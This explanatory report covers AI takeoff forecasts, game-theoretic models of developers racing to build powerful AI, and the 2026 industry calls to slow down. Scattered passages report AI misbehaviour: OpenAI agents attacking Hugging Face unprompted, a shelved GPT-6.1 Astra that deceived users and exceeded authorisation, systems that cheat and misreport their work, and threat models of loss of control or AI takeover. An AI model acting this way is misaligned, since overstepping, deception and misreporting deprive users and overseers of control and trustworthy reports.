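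| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's work AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the team's full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are close together but not independent, because most of the methods rely on recent data from Anthropic. The earliest date is also the least secure. In August, the probability of a 1.7 speed-up by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up therefore relies on combinations of assumptions that the team had considered very unlikely. The model may also be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues haven't been able to establish why its forecast missed.

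In a typical run that matches the speed-up, AI's research judgement had already caught up with the median researcher's by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Kirgis and colleagues' tests, in which agents showed poor judgement. Those agents used an older model, so the assumption could still be right, but there is little direct evidence for it. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later, because AI's contribution in the typical run had been growing even faster than this requirement implied.

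The group has revised its forecasts in both directions. In its best-known work, the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented this as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning about four in five outcomes would be slower. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation.

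Newspapers treated this as a retreat. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the predicted date for superintelligence was now 2034. The team replied that it had never been confident of 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. In November, Eli Lifland's median date for AI that can replace the best researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027.

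The scenario's predictions about AI's effect on research have an equally uneven record. Second Thoughts cites an earlier assessment by the team that the productivity gain from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. The team now calculates that, if METR is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the scenario. Such large swings suggest that the range of dates the team considers possible is more informative than its median date.

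Other forecasters also underestimated the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If the economy then doubled within a year, there would not have been time for the four-year doubling that he predicted in 2018 would come first.

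Zvi is more cautious about dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and warns against expecting full superintelligence that year. But he would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, unless people had deliberately slowed down.

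## Competition between developers as a game

The speed of takeoff also affects how developers behave. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another, and research becomes ten times as fast once AI takes it over. The leader then gets three months at the faster pace before its rival reaches the same point, which puts it 30 months ahead, measured at today's pace. Stopping for two months of safety tests would cut that lead to 10 months.

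Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. The more a small lead is worth, the more tempting it is to cut corners to keep it. Researchers study this temptation with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Racing to build the first powerful AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ (mu). It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

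score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score. That point seldom decides the race when μ is 10, but when μ is 0.1, a reckless team nearly always beats a more skilled team that takes precautions.

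Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that the *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

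s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, *s* is exactly 1 and there is no risk of disaster. If μ is 1 instead, both teams choose 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time.

The table gives the chance of disaster, from the paper's formulas, under three assumptions about what teams know.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
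|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk but, surprisingly, information usually raises it. For example, two teams might have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2. If each knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each chooses a safety level of half that capability. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.

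Now suppose each team also knows the other's capability. The weaker team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 1.2. To match that score, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

Information can also reassure a team. If the weaker team's capability were only 0.3, the stronger team could take every precaution and still win. Knowing the gap therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. On average, it increases the danger in most of the table's cases, but not in the last one, where enmity is low and skill matters little.

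Extra teams usually add to the risk too, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### Luck, laggards and extra rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck:

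chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a team gains more by cutting corners on safety. Letting teams see each other's capabilities as well as their own raises the risk in highly decisive races but lowers it in others. A fast takeoff would probably make the race more decisive, since a small lead would grow. Letting teams see each other's capabilities is therefore most likely to raise the risk in a fast takeoff, the scenario that people worry about most.

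Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb. They spent far more, kept their work secret and went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but the war also gave the physicists a reason to keep their work secret.

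Secrecy can be dangerous too. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials believed their country was far behind and rushed to build more. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

These models treat the race as a single choice, but a developer that is behind may catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and decide when to deploy it. If enmity is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits to deploy unless it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it risks deploying a version that it doesn't yet understand. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk, so an even race isn't always the most dangerous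 kind.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants chose unsafe development more when they had fallen behind, but the data didn't support the predicted difference between higher and lower levels of risk. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play the same game, unsafe development always pays more in the current round, but a company that keeps choosing it may lose everything at the end. That loss doesn't affect the rival's winnings, so the experiment can't show how people would behave when a disaster would hit everyone.

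Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between companies in which a catastrophe at one destroys the value of all of them. Slowing down gives safety research more time. A lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the industry's total hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is how much each discounts a month's delay. κ (kappa) is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the sum is about 8.3 percentage points. If the labs decided together, it would be 0.25 percentage points, because they would take the whole hazard into account and one of them would win the prize anyway.

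| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three racing labs would match it, so these figures are not findings. The differences between the rows are more informative, though they still depend on that starting point. The common rule also maximises only the labs' own interests, so it leaves out the losses to everyone else from delay, such as waiting years longer for better medicine.

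Gan finds that publishing everything would remove the race. If every lab released each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, a lab that published a month late would still have a month's head start.

### When rivals would rather hold back

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI.) Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the rivals think it would be.

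Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, they develop AI carefully and share benefits worth 7 to each. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 6. Any racing may also cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If they put the chance of disaster at 10%, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

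| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 7, 7 | 1.8, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 1.8 | 5.4, 5.4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets more by racing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and get 5.4, although they could have had 7.

If they put the chance of disaster at 50%, nothing else needs to change:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 7, 7 | 1, 5 |
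| **A races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B holds back and to race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both developers holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both racing, so each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when the perceived chance of disaster passes 30%.

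If the two developers disagree about the risk, one optimist is enough to start the race. For example, if A puts the risk at 10% and B puts it at 50%, A races whatever B does. B expects this and races too, despite its fears.

The outcome also depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calls this advantage *W*, and gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the loser 1 − *W*. A side that races has a safety level of 0.85, while a moratorium is completely safe. Suppose two sides are evenly matched, racing alone raises a side's chance of winning to 73%, and, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if *W* is above about 0.47 and a stag hunt if it is between about 0.2 and 0.47. Below about 0.2, each side does better to hold back even if the other races. A faster takeoff would raise *W*,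 so it could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to race even if it trusts the other to hold back.

### What makes cooperation likely

In the stag hunt above, A should hold back if it thinks B is likely enough to do the same. If *q* is the probability that B holds back, the condition is:

7q + 1(1 − q) > 5q + 3(1 − q)

This is true when *q* is above one half. If the chance of disaster were 90%, A would need only about 6% confidence in B.

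In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use the general form of this inequality to find what makes cooperation between companies more likely. Greater trust raises *q*. Larger shared benefits raise the 7, and protection for a company that holds back alone raises the 1. Liability and regulation can lower the 5 and the 3 by making it less profitable to neglect safety.

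Companies can also set rules for themselves. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples, the nuclear industry's inspection system and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with penalties.

Cooperation is easier when rivals meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other for cheating. A rapid takeoff would make the race more like a game they play only once. If a company can get years ahead before its rivals respond, it has little reason to fear their response.

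*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that can respond to each other. Each chooses its speed at every moment, while safety advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster. Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, and that the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety.

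If both firms race, their profits each grow by about 10% a year, compared with about 5% if both keep to the pace of safety. So if the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, racing pays better for both and neither will stay at the safe pace. Between 5% and 10%, both firms racing or both keeping to the safe pace can be an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt. Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing. Its profit growth would fall from 20% to 10% while it waited, but it would avoid a risk of disaster greater than 10% a year.

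Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Firms in their model keep adjusting, so seeing a rival's progress lets a firm check that the rival is keeping to the safe pace. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information comes from a different kind of race, in which teams choose only once and learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners. Transparency is therefore most useful when firms already have a safe pace to enforce.

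A leader might also persuade a rival to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer, but if the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only when the gap between the two is of certain sizes.

### The Manhattan Trap

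Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for a state to race to superintelligence are also reasons not to. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and draw three conclusions.

A rival that expected a state to gain a decisive advantage from AI would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Such an advantage requires a very sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden leap leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, so the state would be more likely to lose control of it. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic. The few people in charge of the AI would also have a decisive advantage over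 their own country, which makes a coup easier and defeats the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States should build one. It should hold back only if something, such as an agreement with inspections, lets it trust China enough to put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

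The argument is strongest against people who want to race because they expect a very fast takeoff, since they can't easily dismiss the danger of losing control. But it shows only that the prize and the danger grow together, not which grows faster. Whether the game is a stag hunt depends on how likely loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. The people who decide may also judge the outcomes differently from their country as a whole. For example, a leader who expects to control the AI might not see a concentration of power as a harm.

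Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from most civilian AI. This looks harder than it did in 2024, because companies now use the models they sell to do much of their own AI research.

### How realistic the models are

Nearly all of these models assume that safety slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety. That assumption is probably true of precautions such as months of testing before a lab trains a stronger model, but it is less true of work that makes AI reliable. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A lab that delegates its research to such systems would work faster if it fixed these faults.

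Slowing down may also delay a lab less than it seems. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of its compute used for capability research takes 22 months to get through takeoff instead of 18, because its stock of chips doubles every six months. But a four-month delay could still be a serious disadvantage if the lab's rivals didn't slow down too.

Safety improvements don't always reduce risk as much as they could, because developers may respond by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Stafford and colleagues find that the response can even outweigh the improvement, because rivals who had been too afraid to use a dangerous technology may start once it becomes slightly safer.

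The assumption that one winner takes everything is weaker. Askell and colleagues point out that companies often do better by entering a market late, because they can copy the pioneer's research and avoid its mistakes. AI development may also have no end point, and developers would then compete to stay ahead indefinitely. So far, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shut the other out by being first.

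Developers could still race dangerously for a smaller prize. In Gan's model, the prize is only half of the industry's value, and a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other has just a 55% chance of winning it. Halving the effect of a head start lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 29 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. But the labs still get through takeoff more than twice as fast as they would under a common rule.

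## Why developers race and whether they can slow down together

In a race model, the researcher sets the value of winning and the danger of the technology, but real developers have to form their own beliefs about both, and about each other, with a lot of money and their careers at stake.

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Several leading AI companies exist because their founders didn't trust someone else to build powerful AI first. The founders hoped to make AI safer, but each new company added a competitor. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI, partly over safety, and started Anthropic in 2021. Musk also fell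 out with OpenAI and founded xAI (now SpaceXAI) in 2023.

The same reasoning still motivates developers today. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company understands the risks but feels compelled to race because it believes someone less careful would otherwise get there first, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

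This argument works if a new company changes only who wins. Suppose an existing developer has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a more careful newcomer would have a 10% chance. If the newcomer joins and is equally likely to win, the overall risk falls to 15%. But competition gives both companies a reason to hurry. If hurrying adds more than five percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. Founders have to estimate this effect, and they have a strong incentive to underestimate it.

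Amodei thinks a careful company can also make its rivals more responsible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals both to adopt better practices and to race to superintelligence. By Amodei's account, Anthropic could still set an example from second place.

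### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning developers can take too much risk as a group, a problem Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any member of a group can take a risky step alone, whoever is most optimistic about the step decides for everyone.

Suppose a training run would do more harm than good. Several labs independently judge whether it is worthwhile, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. With one lab, the chance that the run goes ahead is 10%. With five labs, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and with ten it is 65%. If the five labs decided by majority vote, they would wrongly approve the run less than 1% of the time.

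Real labs read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes aren't independent. If all five had exactly the same blind spot, the chance of a mistake would be 10% with or without a vote. The curse also gets worse after the first lab acts, because the others must then decide whether to let that lab build the system alone, rather than whether anyone should build it. One lab's error can therefore start a race among labs that had judged correctly.

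### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes caution and cooperation look like ways to lose. An actual race also pressures developers to neglect safety and raises the risk of conflict, and the winner may gain too much power.

Talking about a race can also help cause one. In the stag hunt with a 50% chance of disaster, each developer should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If speeches about an all-out race lower each developer's estimate from 60% to 40%, both start racing, although neither wanted to. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference, because each developer races whatever it expects the other to do.

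In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to superintelligence, and that American claims of such a race could provoke one. China's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, fits his view because its main targets were for AI adoption across the economy.

Some argue that the rivalry between developers is real, whether or not people call it a race. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was to develop superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI would also compete fiercely even if China had no AI industry. But commercial rivalry is much weaker than a contest between governments for a decisive advantage, and evidence of commercial rivalry doesn't show that governments are in such a contest.

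President Trump describes the second kind. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. (He uses "super intelligence" as a new official name for AI in general.)

China's president, Xi Jinping, was more measured on a visit to the White House that month, saying people must ensure that AI development is "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments agreed to talk regularly about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops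 AI. Trump said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

China's state media were hostile to an American-led slowdown. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while cooperating with it on safety.

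### The calls to slow down

The 2026 campaign for a slowdown began among the companies' staff. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research, and says competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories gave up little by signing, but the statement was still useful because in a stag hunt it helps developers to know that their rivals' senior staff would also prefer to hold back.

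Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to accelerate its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. But he argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the danger.

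His plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all expressed support. Altman promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too, and Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman's promise is some evidence for Amodei's theory that good practices spread. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes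 Three-Step Plan*.

Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within two days, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also wanted the United States to move as fast as it could, but he didn't think that should mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. When Trump phoned him during a conference to say that a slowdown would help China, Huang put him on speaker and agreed in front of the audience. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* notes that Nvidia profits directly from more spending on AI. Huang did say that a lab should slow down or stop if it finds it has lost control of its work.

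On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Huang, signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. None of the four commitments slows AI development, which may be why people who disagreed about its pace could all sign.

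So far these have mostly been words. The main exception is giving outside evaluators access, which is a real concession because it exposes trade secrets. But Zvi says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because of that exposure.

### Delays and shelved releases

OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In tests, Astra had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had gone beyond what users authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and reporting what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

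The timing was bad for OpenAI. Its annual developer conference was about to start, and Anthropic released a new model the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a day later. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI gave up a major launch and perhaps a month or two of sales, but it also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since few customers want an agent that misreports its own work.

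Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that keeping a finished model from the public doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, because the lab can keep building the next one.

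Training delays affect that growth more directly. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other staff are following.

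Delaying the training run from November to January may look substantial to a company whose closest rival is level with it, but it matters much less for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues while the run is on hold, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

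Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on future capabilities. This measure has received less notice than the training delay but could slow progress more, because it applies to every new model rather than just once. If Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, Lifland's median estimates are that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

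Amodei wants a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, because labs would keep using their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. These figures all come from one model of takeoff, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

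Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic gave up much. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already told prospective investors about the delay in a 26 October filing, which warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

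Investors don't seem to have seen six weeks as a serious loss. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay. The rise doesn't show that investors like caution, because funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day.

Other companies didn't obviously follow. Hassabis had backed Amodei's call in September, but according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, the last on 18 November.

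### Leaving or staying

Employees can also quit. Coxon left Anthropic about ten weeks before it went public, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He said that many people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

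David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. He thought OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening safeguards made regular failures inevitable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slower planning and several layers of protection. In a statement quoted by Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

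Five days later, Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow in an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for staying is that someone has to do the safety work. OpenAI shelved Astra because people inside the company tested it and reported what they found. If everyone who worries about the risks leaves, the unilateralist's curse will apply inside a single company, because the most optimistic people will make the decisions.

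The disagreement depends partly on how easily a company could replace a researcher who left. A capabilities researcher may say that leaving would achieve nothing because someone equally good would take the job. By the same reasoning, an easily replaced safety researcher does little good by staying. People can consistently accept the first argument and reject the second only if good safety researchers are much harder to find than good capabilities researchers.

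People give up more by resigning than by signing a statement, so a resignation is better evidence that their belief is sincere, though not that it is true. There is no sign that either resignation directly slowed training, but Coxon's helped make the subject public just before Amodei's essay.

### What a joint slowdown would need

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions by individual companies. In June, before any of the autumn's delays, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them would always refuse. But a stag hunt calls for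 conditional promises, because if every company makes one and can check the others, all of them can safely hold back.

Checking whether companies are keeping to an agreed slowdown is hard. Embedded evaluators could do some of it, but companies' wish for secrecy limits what can be checked, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also wants binding rules for all companies because he says a single one that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

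Companies would also have to agree on what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models that predict better than the limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think other limits would work better, partly because developers could game a perplexity limit. Pachocki himself lists progress outside pretraining as a weakness of the proposal. This weakness is serious because post-training can make a model much more capable while barely changing how well it predicts text, as Kaplan's comparison of models showed.

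Lifland thinks these measures are far too small. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, because the benefits are so large, and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

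Only the first of those reasons depends on what rivals do, so Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would, the obstacle is mistrust, which inspections could reduce. Otherwise, Anthropic has reasons to keep going that would remain even if all its rivals agreed to stop.

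## How long a lead lasts and what rivals might do about it

Whether a company or country can slow down without being overtaken depends partly on its lead, which is how many months or years it is ahead of its nearest rival. Its lead in capability is how much better its AI is at a given moment. The two rise and fall together when AI improves at a steady pace, but if progress accelerates, the lead in capability can grow even while the lead in time stays the same.

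Suppose a rival is four months behind, and each developer's research becomes ten times as fast once AI takes it over. The table shows progress in months at today's pace, counted from when a developer automates its research.

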